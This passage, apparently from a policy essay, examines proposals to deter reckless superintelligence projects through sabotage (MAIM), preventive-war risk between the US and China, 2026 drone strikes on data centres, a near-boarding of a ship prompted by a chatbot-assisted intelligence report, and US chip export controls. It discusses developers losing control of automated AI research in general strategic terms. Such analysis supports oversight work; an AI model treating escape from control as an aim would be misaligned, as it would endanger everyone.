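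Willingness also depends on whether other countries would regard the sabotage as legitimate. In RAND's critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr called the threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance, which a rival could treat as an act of war. They also expect opinion to shift as officials grasp what superintelligence means. That may happen, but for now a missile strike on a data center training an AI model would be an illegal attack on a normal, legal business. The reply also applies much better to a state seeking to rule the world than to a careless company selling software.

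### Whether anyone can see the danger coming

A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects has to be able to recognise them. Jason Ross Arnold (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025) doubts that the United States or China could do this reliably. Spies and satellites are best at detecting chips and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data, which satellites can't photograph. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than American companies were using, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

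Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has finished its report, and it may come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, many with several sites. Spying on all of them would also create tension, because an agent checking a rival's progress looks just like one stealing its methods.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. American sabotage would then be an unprovoked attack. In the opposite case, the United States misses a real breakthrough and does nothing. Each government knows that the other may be making these calculations, which gives both a motive to strike before they are sure.

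Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least comes with remedies, above all inspection. They are right that the problem exists without MAIM, since governments will spy on each other's AI projects and worry about what they find whatever policy they adopt. But a mistaken intelligence report does more damage if leaders have publicly promised to act on such reports.

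Abecassis identified a gap in this remedy. A government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for blackmail on that scale. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to open their data centres because each would rather be inspected than sabotaged by mistake. Iran, however, restricted inspectors after the sabotage of 2021 and again after the bombing of 2025. The United States and China might behave differently if neither had yet attacked the other, but this still seems the hardest objection to MAIM to answer.

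### A red line at fully automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues say that fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, should prompt a response. They consider it the most plausible route to superintelligence and the point at which a developer is most likely to lose control.

Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a red line could be. By then the developer already has systems that can do the research, and the remaining steps might happen too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise his worry as being that the recursion could last only days to weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

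How much time counts as plenty depends on how long each step of the ladder takes. Suppose that an intelligence agency needs one month to detect a recursion and convince its government, which then gives each kind of sabotage six weeks to work before trying the next. These figures are invented and probably optimistic. Covert sabotage would start after one month, overt cyberattacks after two and a half, and physical attacks after four. A three-week recursion would finish before the government acted. A three-month recursion would leave time for covert sabotage and two weeks of cyberattacks. Only a recursion of six months or a year would leave time for the whole sequence. The range "months to years" therefore includes both durations in which the plan would fail and durations in which it could succeed. A government could save time by skipping the lower steps, but the ladder would then no longer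 give the rival a chance to back down.

The line is also blurred. AI systems already speed up the work of AI researchers, and Abecassis expects the speed-up to grow smoothly. A developer can hand over one more task every week without there being a particular week when its research becomes fully automated. Strategists call this salami slicing and worry about the same tactic over Taiwan. A developer can also move toward automated research without aiming for it, since any model that is much better at programming will also be much better at building AI.

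Hendrycks and Khoja answer that precise lines are not always necessary. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

Neither comparison quite fits. When a power grid fails, everyone knows it, and the only uncertainty is how bad the failure must be to cross the line. The automation of research might pass any given level without outsiders noticing. Courts also settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but no court could do so for the United States and China. Ambiguity is useful to a government that wants its rival to stay well back from the line, but it won't deter a rival that honestly believes it is on the safe side.

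Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once inspections exist to support them. An early line would deal with most of the objection, but it would also forbid a great deal of harmless AI, and states would be much less likely to accept it under threat than to negotiate it in a treaty.

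### What delay is worth

Sabotage would probably only slow a leading developer, as Stuxnet slowed Iran, because the developer could resume training from a saved copy. Abecassis argues that this makes the threat too weak, since a state that expects to gain permanent security by winning the race will accept a few months' delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. The rival learns from it that its neighbours are alarmed, and has to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival carries on regardless, it reveals its intentions to everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

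The objection that sabotage only delays a project is weak against MAIM as a way to preserve the balance of power, but strong against MAIM as a way to stop a reckless developer. If the saboteur fears domination by a rival, delay may be enough, because a country with a six-month lead that loses six months no longer has the lead it would need to dominate anyone. If the saboteur fears a loss of control, closing the gap doesn't help by itself. The careless developer builds the same system half a year later, possibly in a greater hurry, and now has a competitor. The delay helps only if people use the time well, for example to learn how to control such systems or to negotiate a halt.

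The RAND critics have a related argument. If a state gives in to the threat and stops, it loses its AI programme, and if it ignores the threat and suffers an attack, it also loses its AI programme. It might as well try its luck. A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Let $V$ be what the state expects to gain by finishing the project, compared with stopping. Let $p$ be the chance that sabotage prevents this, and let $C$ be how much worse it is to be sabotaged than to stop voluntarily. Carrying on is the better bet whenever

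$$(1-p)V > pC.$$

If $C$ is zero, as the RAND critics in effect suppose, carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If $C$ is a tenth of $V$, sabotage has to succeed at least 91 percent of the time to deter, and if $C$ equals $V$, it has to succeed half the time. MAIM would therefore deter reckless governments least, because they consider only the benefits of finishing. A government that worries about losing control of its own system will put a low value on finishing it, so a modest threat may be enough to stop it.

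Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to reduce what a state gives up by stopping. If the threat applies only to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, a state that complies can keep the rest of its AI industry, while a state that defies the threat may lose data centres that it needs for other purposes. $C$ is then well above zero. This works only if outsiders can tell the risky methods from the others, so the problem of observation applies here too. Their other answer is that a defiant state would face "sober next steps" from its rivals. This also raises $C$, but through punishment rather than denial, and punishment carries a greater danger of war.

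### Unknown attackers and uncertain leads

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country under attack by advanced AI may not be able to tell who is behind it, because such systems could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who the saboteur is.

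That is true, and it answers the objection as far as deterrence goes, but it leaves a problem with stability. A government whose training run fails may blame the wrong country, or blame a foreign power for a software fault. Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps of the ladder to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but the covert step works best if the rival never learns that it was sabotaged. A government could privately warn the rival at the same time, but it would then give up the secrecy that made covert sabotage safe.

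Wildeford and Delaney also question whether any country will get far enough ahead to dominate. In 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and noted that it could probably steal an American model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in a weapon or a product. If so, no government would reach a point where it had to either attack a rival or submit to it.

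Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has run a full recursion, so this technical question remains open. If Mazarr is right, fear of domination gives states little reason to threaten their rivals. The danger of a loss of control would remain, but it is less clear that a government would risk a war over a danger that its rival's citizens share.

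### If only missiles are left

Better computer security could make MAIM more dangerous. Developers with state backing may become much harder to hack, especially once they can use many AI systems to find and repair flaws in their own software. Better surveillance could also make it harder to plant insiders. The second and third steps of the ladder would then no longer be available, and a government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles, perhaps at the wrong building.

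Hendrycks and Khoja note that defending an AI project against all its present weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort and slow the developer down. That may be true for a few years, but the proposed pact against hardening would do little to keep projects vulnerable after that. Satellites could reveal an underground data centre, but no state can verify that its rival has left its software badly defended. And no company will agree to leave known flaws unrepaired when criminals could use them too.

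### Data centres under fire in 2026

When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper, physical attack was the most hypothetical part of the escalation ladder. Since then, two countries at war have shown how vulnerable data centres are.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. In September AWS gave up trying to restore what it had hosted at two of the three sites and nowhere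 else.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex within four days, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one that serves the social network VKontakte. The attacks followed Russian strikes on data centres in Ukraine. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not three at once. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that the three Yandex sites held the company's supercomputers, which run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

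It is unclear how much the strikes were aimed at AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's AI plans, while the Council on Foreign Relations treats them as retaliation. Neither suggests that Ukraine was trying to prevent a loss of control over AI. Russia was also not about to build superintelligence, as by one estimate it is three to five years behind the United States and China.

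The attacks nevertheless support one claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, that a cheap weapon can disable a very expensive building for a long time. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes someone asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can destroy. Air defences failed to protect the Yandex sites, and Brookings doubts that reinforced walls, jamming or air defence would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

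The Ukrainian strikes also weaken one of RAND's arguments. Mazarr and his colleagues say that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But Yandex's services failed across Russia after Ukraine hit just three sites. The largest AI training runs may come to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, so an attacker who wanted only to stop the most advanced work might need to hit far fewer targets than RAND assumes. These campuses will be much bigger than anything Ukraine has hit, however. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the Kaluga site, one of the three, draws 63 megawatts. The Modern War Institute mentions a planned campus in Texas of 11 gigawatts, about 175 times as much. A few small drones would not disable a campus that size unless they hit something the whole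 site depends on.

Distance and politics protect American and Chinese data centres better than walls do. Ukraine and Iran were already at war when they struck data centres, and had little more to lose by doing so. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would start a war, so the Modern War Institute thinks that sites on a country's own territory are fairly safe from all but the most aggressive attackers. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to losing its data centres, but this is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to such an attack in peacetime.

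Two details from these attacks count against MAIM. First, most AWS customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, and an AI developer with copies of its weights elsewhere could do the same if it had the chips. Second, the strikes on Yandex and the others interrupted payments, taxi services and online shopping, and reportedly made Russian courts postpone hearings. This was partly because two of the Yandex sites ran AI and ordinary cloud services in the same buildings. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could identify such sites, but a physical attack on one would still cut off its ordinary customers.

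Some RAND analysts propose the opposite of MAIM, which is to make AI infrastructure harder to destroy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and defend their data centres so that a first strike would be pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to deter conflict, as it did between the nuclear superpowers. Resilient infrastructure would make a war over AI less tempting, and it suits a world in which AI advances gradually and no single project is a mortal threat. But if a developer were building something it could not control, the same defences would make that developer harder to stop.

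## Whether fear of a rival's AI could start a war

No country has yet gone to war over AI itself, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. The drones that hit data centres in 2026 were used in wars that had begun for other reasons. The available evidence is indirect: a theory about why states attack rivals that are growing stronger, a RAND study that applies the theory to AI, some crisis exercises, and a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

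### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things both sides would like to keep, so there is usually a peaceful deal both should prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

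Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. This year they are equally strong, so each can expect 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10) and would do better with an even split. Next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 80 from a war and its rival could expect nothing, so it would have no reason to honour an even split. The weakening state can foresee this. It can fight now for an expected 40, or wait and accept whatever the stronger state chooses to leave it.

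Even if the stronger state is sincere this year, that doesn't help, and openness may not help either. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to AI by considering a government that fears the United States alone will acquire very powerful AI and use it to end that government's sovereignty. AI makes American promises harder to believe for two reasons. First, it could make the United States so much richer and more powerful that penalties which look serious today would seem trivial. Second, the country's leaders may be replaced, or overwhelming power may change them.

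This theory is about a rival that controls its AI and might misuse it. Loss of control is a different danger, because the rival's own leaders would suffer from it too and don't want it to happen. But a reckless project and an ambitious one look much the same from outside, and a government that fears either has the same reason to strike early.

### RAND's answer: unlikely, but it depends on what leaders believe

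In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to judge how likely a preventive attack is. They set technical questions aside and asked what the political consequences would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) upset the balance of power. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

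Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to an attack. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The study's final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

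A simple inequality shows how the variables work together. Let $L$ be what a state would lose if its rival used AI to dominate it, $q$ the chance that this will happen, $s$ the chance that an attack would prevent it, and $W$ the expected cost of the war that might follow. Attacking is the better bet only if

$$s\,q\,L > W.$$

As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone decisive superiority, a 50 percent chance that the rival would get there first, and a 20 percent chance that the rival would then use it to destroy them. That makes $q$ 5 percent. If an attack has an even chance of working, it is worthwhile only if the expected loss from war, $W$, is below 2.5 percent of $L$. With the same chance of success, leaders who were certain of all three points would accept a war with $W$ up to half of $L$. If the attack is sure to cause a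 nuclear war as ruinous as defeat, $W$ equals $L$, and no belief about AI can make attacking worthwhile.

The danger comes from leaders who expect to keep the fighting small. Even the doubtful government in this example would attack if it counted only a ruinous war as a loss and put the chance of one below 2.5 percent. An optimistic general could easily arrive at a figure that low. Similarly, according to the RAND study, leaders who think force can save them from subjugation without setting off a general war "might roll the iron dice".

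An attack is most likely, according to the study, if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and whoever gets there first to keep the advantage. Clark sees a dilemma here for anyone who advises governments. Officials ought to know how powerful AI may become, but the more firmly they believe it, the more likely they are to attack. People who want governments to stop reckless developers face the same dilemma, since no government will act until it takes the danger seriously.

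The inequality also suggests why a state might fight harder to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. A country that already has AGI knows what it can do, while one that fears a rival's future AGI has to guess. The first country may also expect its AI to make an attack more effective and retaliation weaker. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the likeliest attacker is a front-runner protecting its lead, which may itself be the reckless developer. MAIM assumes roughly the reverse, that worried rivals would sabotage whoever is ahead.

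Opinions on the overall risk vary widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme and the RAND study at the low one. The study's judgement that the risk is low is based on theory and scenarios, since there is no frequency to measure. Even a low risk, such as a few percent, would be appalling for a war between the United States and China.

### Nuclear weapons limit what AI can change

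Fearon doubts that AI could shift power between nuclear states as far as his own theory would require. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the opponent could respond in many ways, such as using decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its systems from networks or finding another way to deliver a bomb. Even a country that AI had made far richer and better armed could not safely invade such an opponent.

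If Fearon is right, $L$ is much smaller for the United States and China than MAIM's proponents suppose, and neither has much reason to start a war over the other's AI. Countries without nuclear weapons would still have reason to worry, but they are the least able to attack a superpower's data centres.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, but a government that fears its rival will soon be able to carry one out could still attack. Rendall and colleagues describe how such mistakes might happen. Governments can't count AI as they count missiles, so two of them may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. One side may not know that a secret cyberattack has already damaged its forces. Both could then enter a war expecting to win.

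The collection's contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, who also studied attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the worst danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, and that a quicker and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Brundage seems to have the better argument about reckless developers, because although a quick race might give governments less time to misjudge each other, it would also give them less time to notice a project going wrong.

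### What people playing officials chose

RAND has also used an exercise to explore how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, in which participants discuss a crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course to the president. Participants first receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They later learn that a leading American company has passed a threshold it says amounts to AGI and wants direct government support.

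Participants mostly looked for ways to speed up American AI and understand the situation better. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. An attack on China does not appear among the main findings, although participants considered measures that could have made relations with China less stable.

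The recommendations followed from what people already believed. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. They had all heard the same scenario, so the split fits the RAND study's emphasis on belief. The exercise is weak evidence of how a frightened cabinet would behave, because its participants did not have to live with the consequences.

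### A proposal to rehearse intervention, and whether China is racing

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed in *Superpowers and AGI* that American policymakers rehearse a crisis to find out "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. The paper's nine recommendations also include setting up diplomatic channels with China about AI, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

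So Stokes recommends rehearsing a decision, and the officials rehearsing it could decide not to intervene. Epoch Times' *通用AI或很快出現 智庫籲美評估應對手段* (2026) fairly describes the proposal in its headline, which says a think tank is urging the United States to assess its means of response. Other headlines from those weeks were more sensational. It is unclear whether Mark (2026), *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers*, refers to CNAS, but CNAS did not recommend bombing. An exercise held in calm conditions might make a rash attack less likely if officials learned from it that they had no agreed threshold for acting. It could also alarm China, which would have to guess whether the United States was only studying an intervention or preparing for one.

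China may not be sprinting toward AGI, in which case there would be no sprint to intervene against. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into such a race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in other directions, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government policy.

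These are judgements about intentions, which China could hide or change within months. But for now they weaken the case for any preventive attack by the United States. The crisis in Two Moonshots starts with a secret Chinese decision to sprint for AGI. A government that expects such a decision may be too quick to believe a report that China has made it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

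In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to help write the report, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

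Armed troops were getting ready to board the ship and military planes were already in the air before officials caught the error, according to the part of CNN's account reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials then looked harder at the report, which came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, and found out how the analyst had produced it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

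One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested a boarding. But a false warning in a report that one analyst wrote with a chatbot did bring armed forces to the point of acting against a nuclear power before anyone checked where the report's central claim had come from. The incident shows that a late check can still work, because officials were willing to call the operation off.

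A false warning about an AI project would probably be harder to catch. A boarding party could have opened the crates, but nobody can inspect a distant data centre that way, and a missile would destroy the evidence along with the chips. Leaders who believed a rival was weeks away from superintelligence would also be less patient with an official who asked to check the evidence again. The participants in Two Moonshots who wanted to bypass normal procedures would have skipped the kind of check that stopped this operation.

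This happened without any enemy deception, but a rival or a third party that wanted to provoke an attack on a data centre could try to plant a similar error. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reported that in August, a month before the story broke, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

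Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry ignored this near miss because it was preoccupied with imaginary disasters involving rogue AI. The two worries are more closely related than Biddle allows. A false claim that a rival is about to lose control of its AI could do a lot of damage, because it would be frightening, urgent and hard to check.

### Resilience and reassurance

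Several researchers have looked for ways to make an attack less tempting without threatening anyone. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal, AGI Rideout, requires the least trust. The United States would make AI infrastructure harder to destroy and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive whatever the rival built. The RAND study on preventive attack also favours dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that no small group of sites is critical. This lowers $s$ in the inequality whether or not the other side is honest.

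Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not meant to limit the pace of progress towards AGI. This is its main weakness as an answer to recklessness. A careless developer could carry on as before, and defences designed to survive a rival's weapons might be of little use against an AI that nobody controlled.

Mazarr's proposal depends more on cooperation. The formal promises between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects would be one part of what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough by themselves, and that a single profound threshold on the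 way to superintelligence could change both sides' calculations. From outside, each country's effort to keep up may also be hard to distinguish from racing.

To address the commitment problem, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could demonstrate restraint, meaning convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. An aggressive government would give the same assurances as a peaceful one, so the assurances are credible only if an aggressive government would lose too much by faking them.

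They analyse this as a game in which one state signals restraint and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the first state acquires overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. An expensive gesture of goodwill achieves nothing in this game, because the money is gone whatever the state does later. An aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked, so it would also pay for the gesture. A pledge reassures the rival only if an aggressive state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination.

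A damaged reputation is unlikely to do that much harm to a state that dominates the world, since it can ignore what others think of it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. Congress could take more control over decisions to strike first, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the US government is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

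Restraint is least convincing to the adversaries who are most afraid. Patell and Guest concede that it would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs to reassure an adversary who is sure both that the United States will gain decisive superiority and that it wants to use that superiority. An adversary with doubts is easier to reassure. In the earlier example, persuading the worried government that the chance of hostile use was 10 percent instead of 20 would halve $q$, and with it the losses the government would accept from a war.

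Even a fully believable pledge by a government not to use its AI against others covers only deliberate misuse, because the government can't keep that promise for a system it has lost control of. To reassure a rival about that danger, it would have to show how carefully its developers were working, which would be hard to do without letting outsiders inspect their work.

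## Denying computing power: American chip controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has held back China's AI developers by restricting sales of advanced AI chips, without attacking them or threatening sabotage. These controls are the only large attempt now in force to limit developers' computing power. Their stated purpose is national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the latest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention loss of control. But a government that wanted to stop a reckless developer abroad would probably start with chips too, so four years of controls on China are the best available evidence of what that would achieve.

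### Why chips, and how the rules have changed

Few companies can make the chips that frontier developers need. America's Nvidia designs most of them and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce about six million AI chips in 2026, few enough for officials to have some hope of tracking them. Chips also have to be physically shipped, whereas an algorithm can be emailed. American rules cover chips made in Taiwan because they apply to foreign goods that depend on American technology. They also restrict chipmaking machines, so that China can't simply make its own chips.

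The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip export rules and grants licences. Its first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell chips above a certain performance to China. The rule did not cover chips that exchanged data slowly enough, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. BIS closed that gap a year later. The 2023 rules changed which chips needed a licence but kept the requirement for the whole of China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

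In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left an opening for sales to Chinese companies outside China, and BIS took a year to clarify that such sales still needed a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips reached these companies in the meantime.

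BIS also made some sales to China itself easier. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the seller has to check who the customer is, have the chips tested in the United States, and certify that American buyers have enough supply. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume.

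### The rule against renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not covered by its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could import Nvidia's chips and let a Chinese developer train a model on them from Beijing.

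By October 2026 this loophole had become very large. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, put China's foreign cloud capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Its flagship is half as powerful as an H100, so that output equals roughly 750,000 H100s. Chinese developers may therefore have been renting more computing power abroad than Huawei could supply in a year.

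The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. It does not ban renting computing power as such. The rule applies when the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese.

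"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ H100s.}$$

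This is tiny compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips used in frontier training. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as a whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among its sites. A developer could still rent a little from each of many unconnected operators, but it would need more than 130 of them to assemble 100,000 H100s, and training one model across so many sites would be slow and awkward.

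The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. An operator that bought them to serve local banks needs a licence before it switches to serving a large Chinese developer. Operators already serving such developers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

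One weakness is that sellers and operators have to know who their customers are, which gives Chinese developers a reason to rent through shell companies. The legal basis is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier rentals contestable, and Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. Congress could settle the matter. According to Introl, the House has voted 369 to 22 to pass a Remote Access Security Act aimed at the same loophole.

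### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so analysts usually measure China's lag by comparing downloadable models with the closed ones that American companies sell access to. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best downloadable model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and identifies the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

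In hacking the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which the top downloadable model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two further estimates:

| What the estimate compares | Downloadable models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
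| General ability, Epoch AI's average (Mozilla) | Several | About 4 months |
| Length of task that models can complete (Mozilla) | Several | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All of these compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

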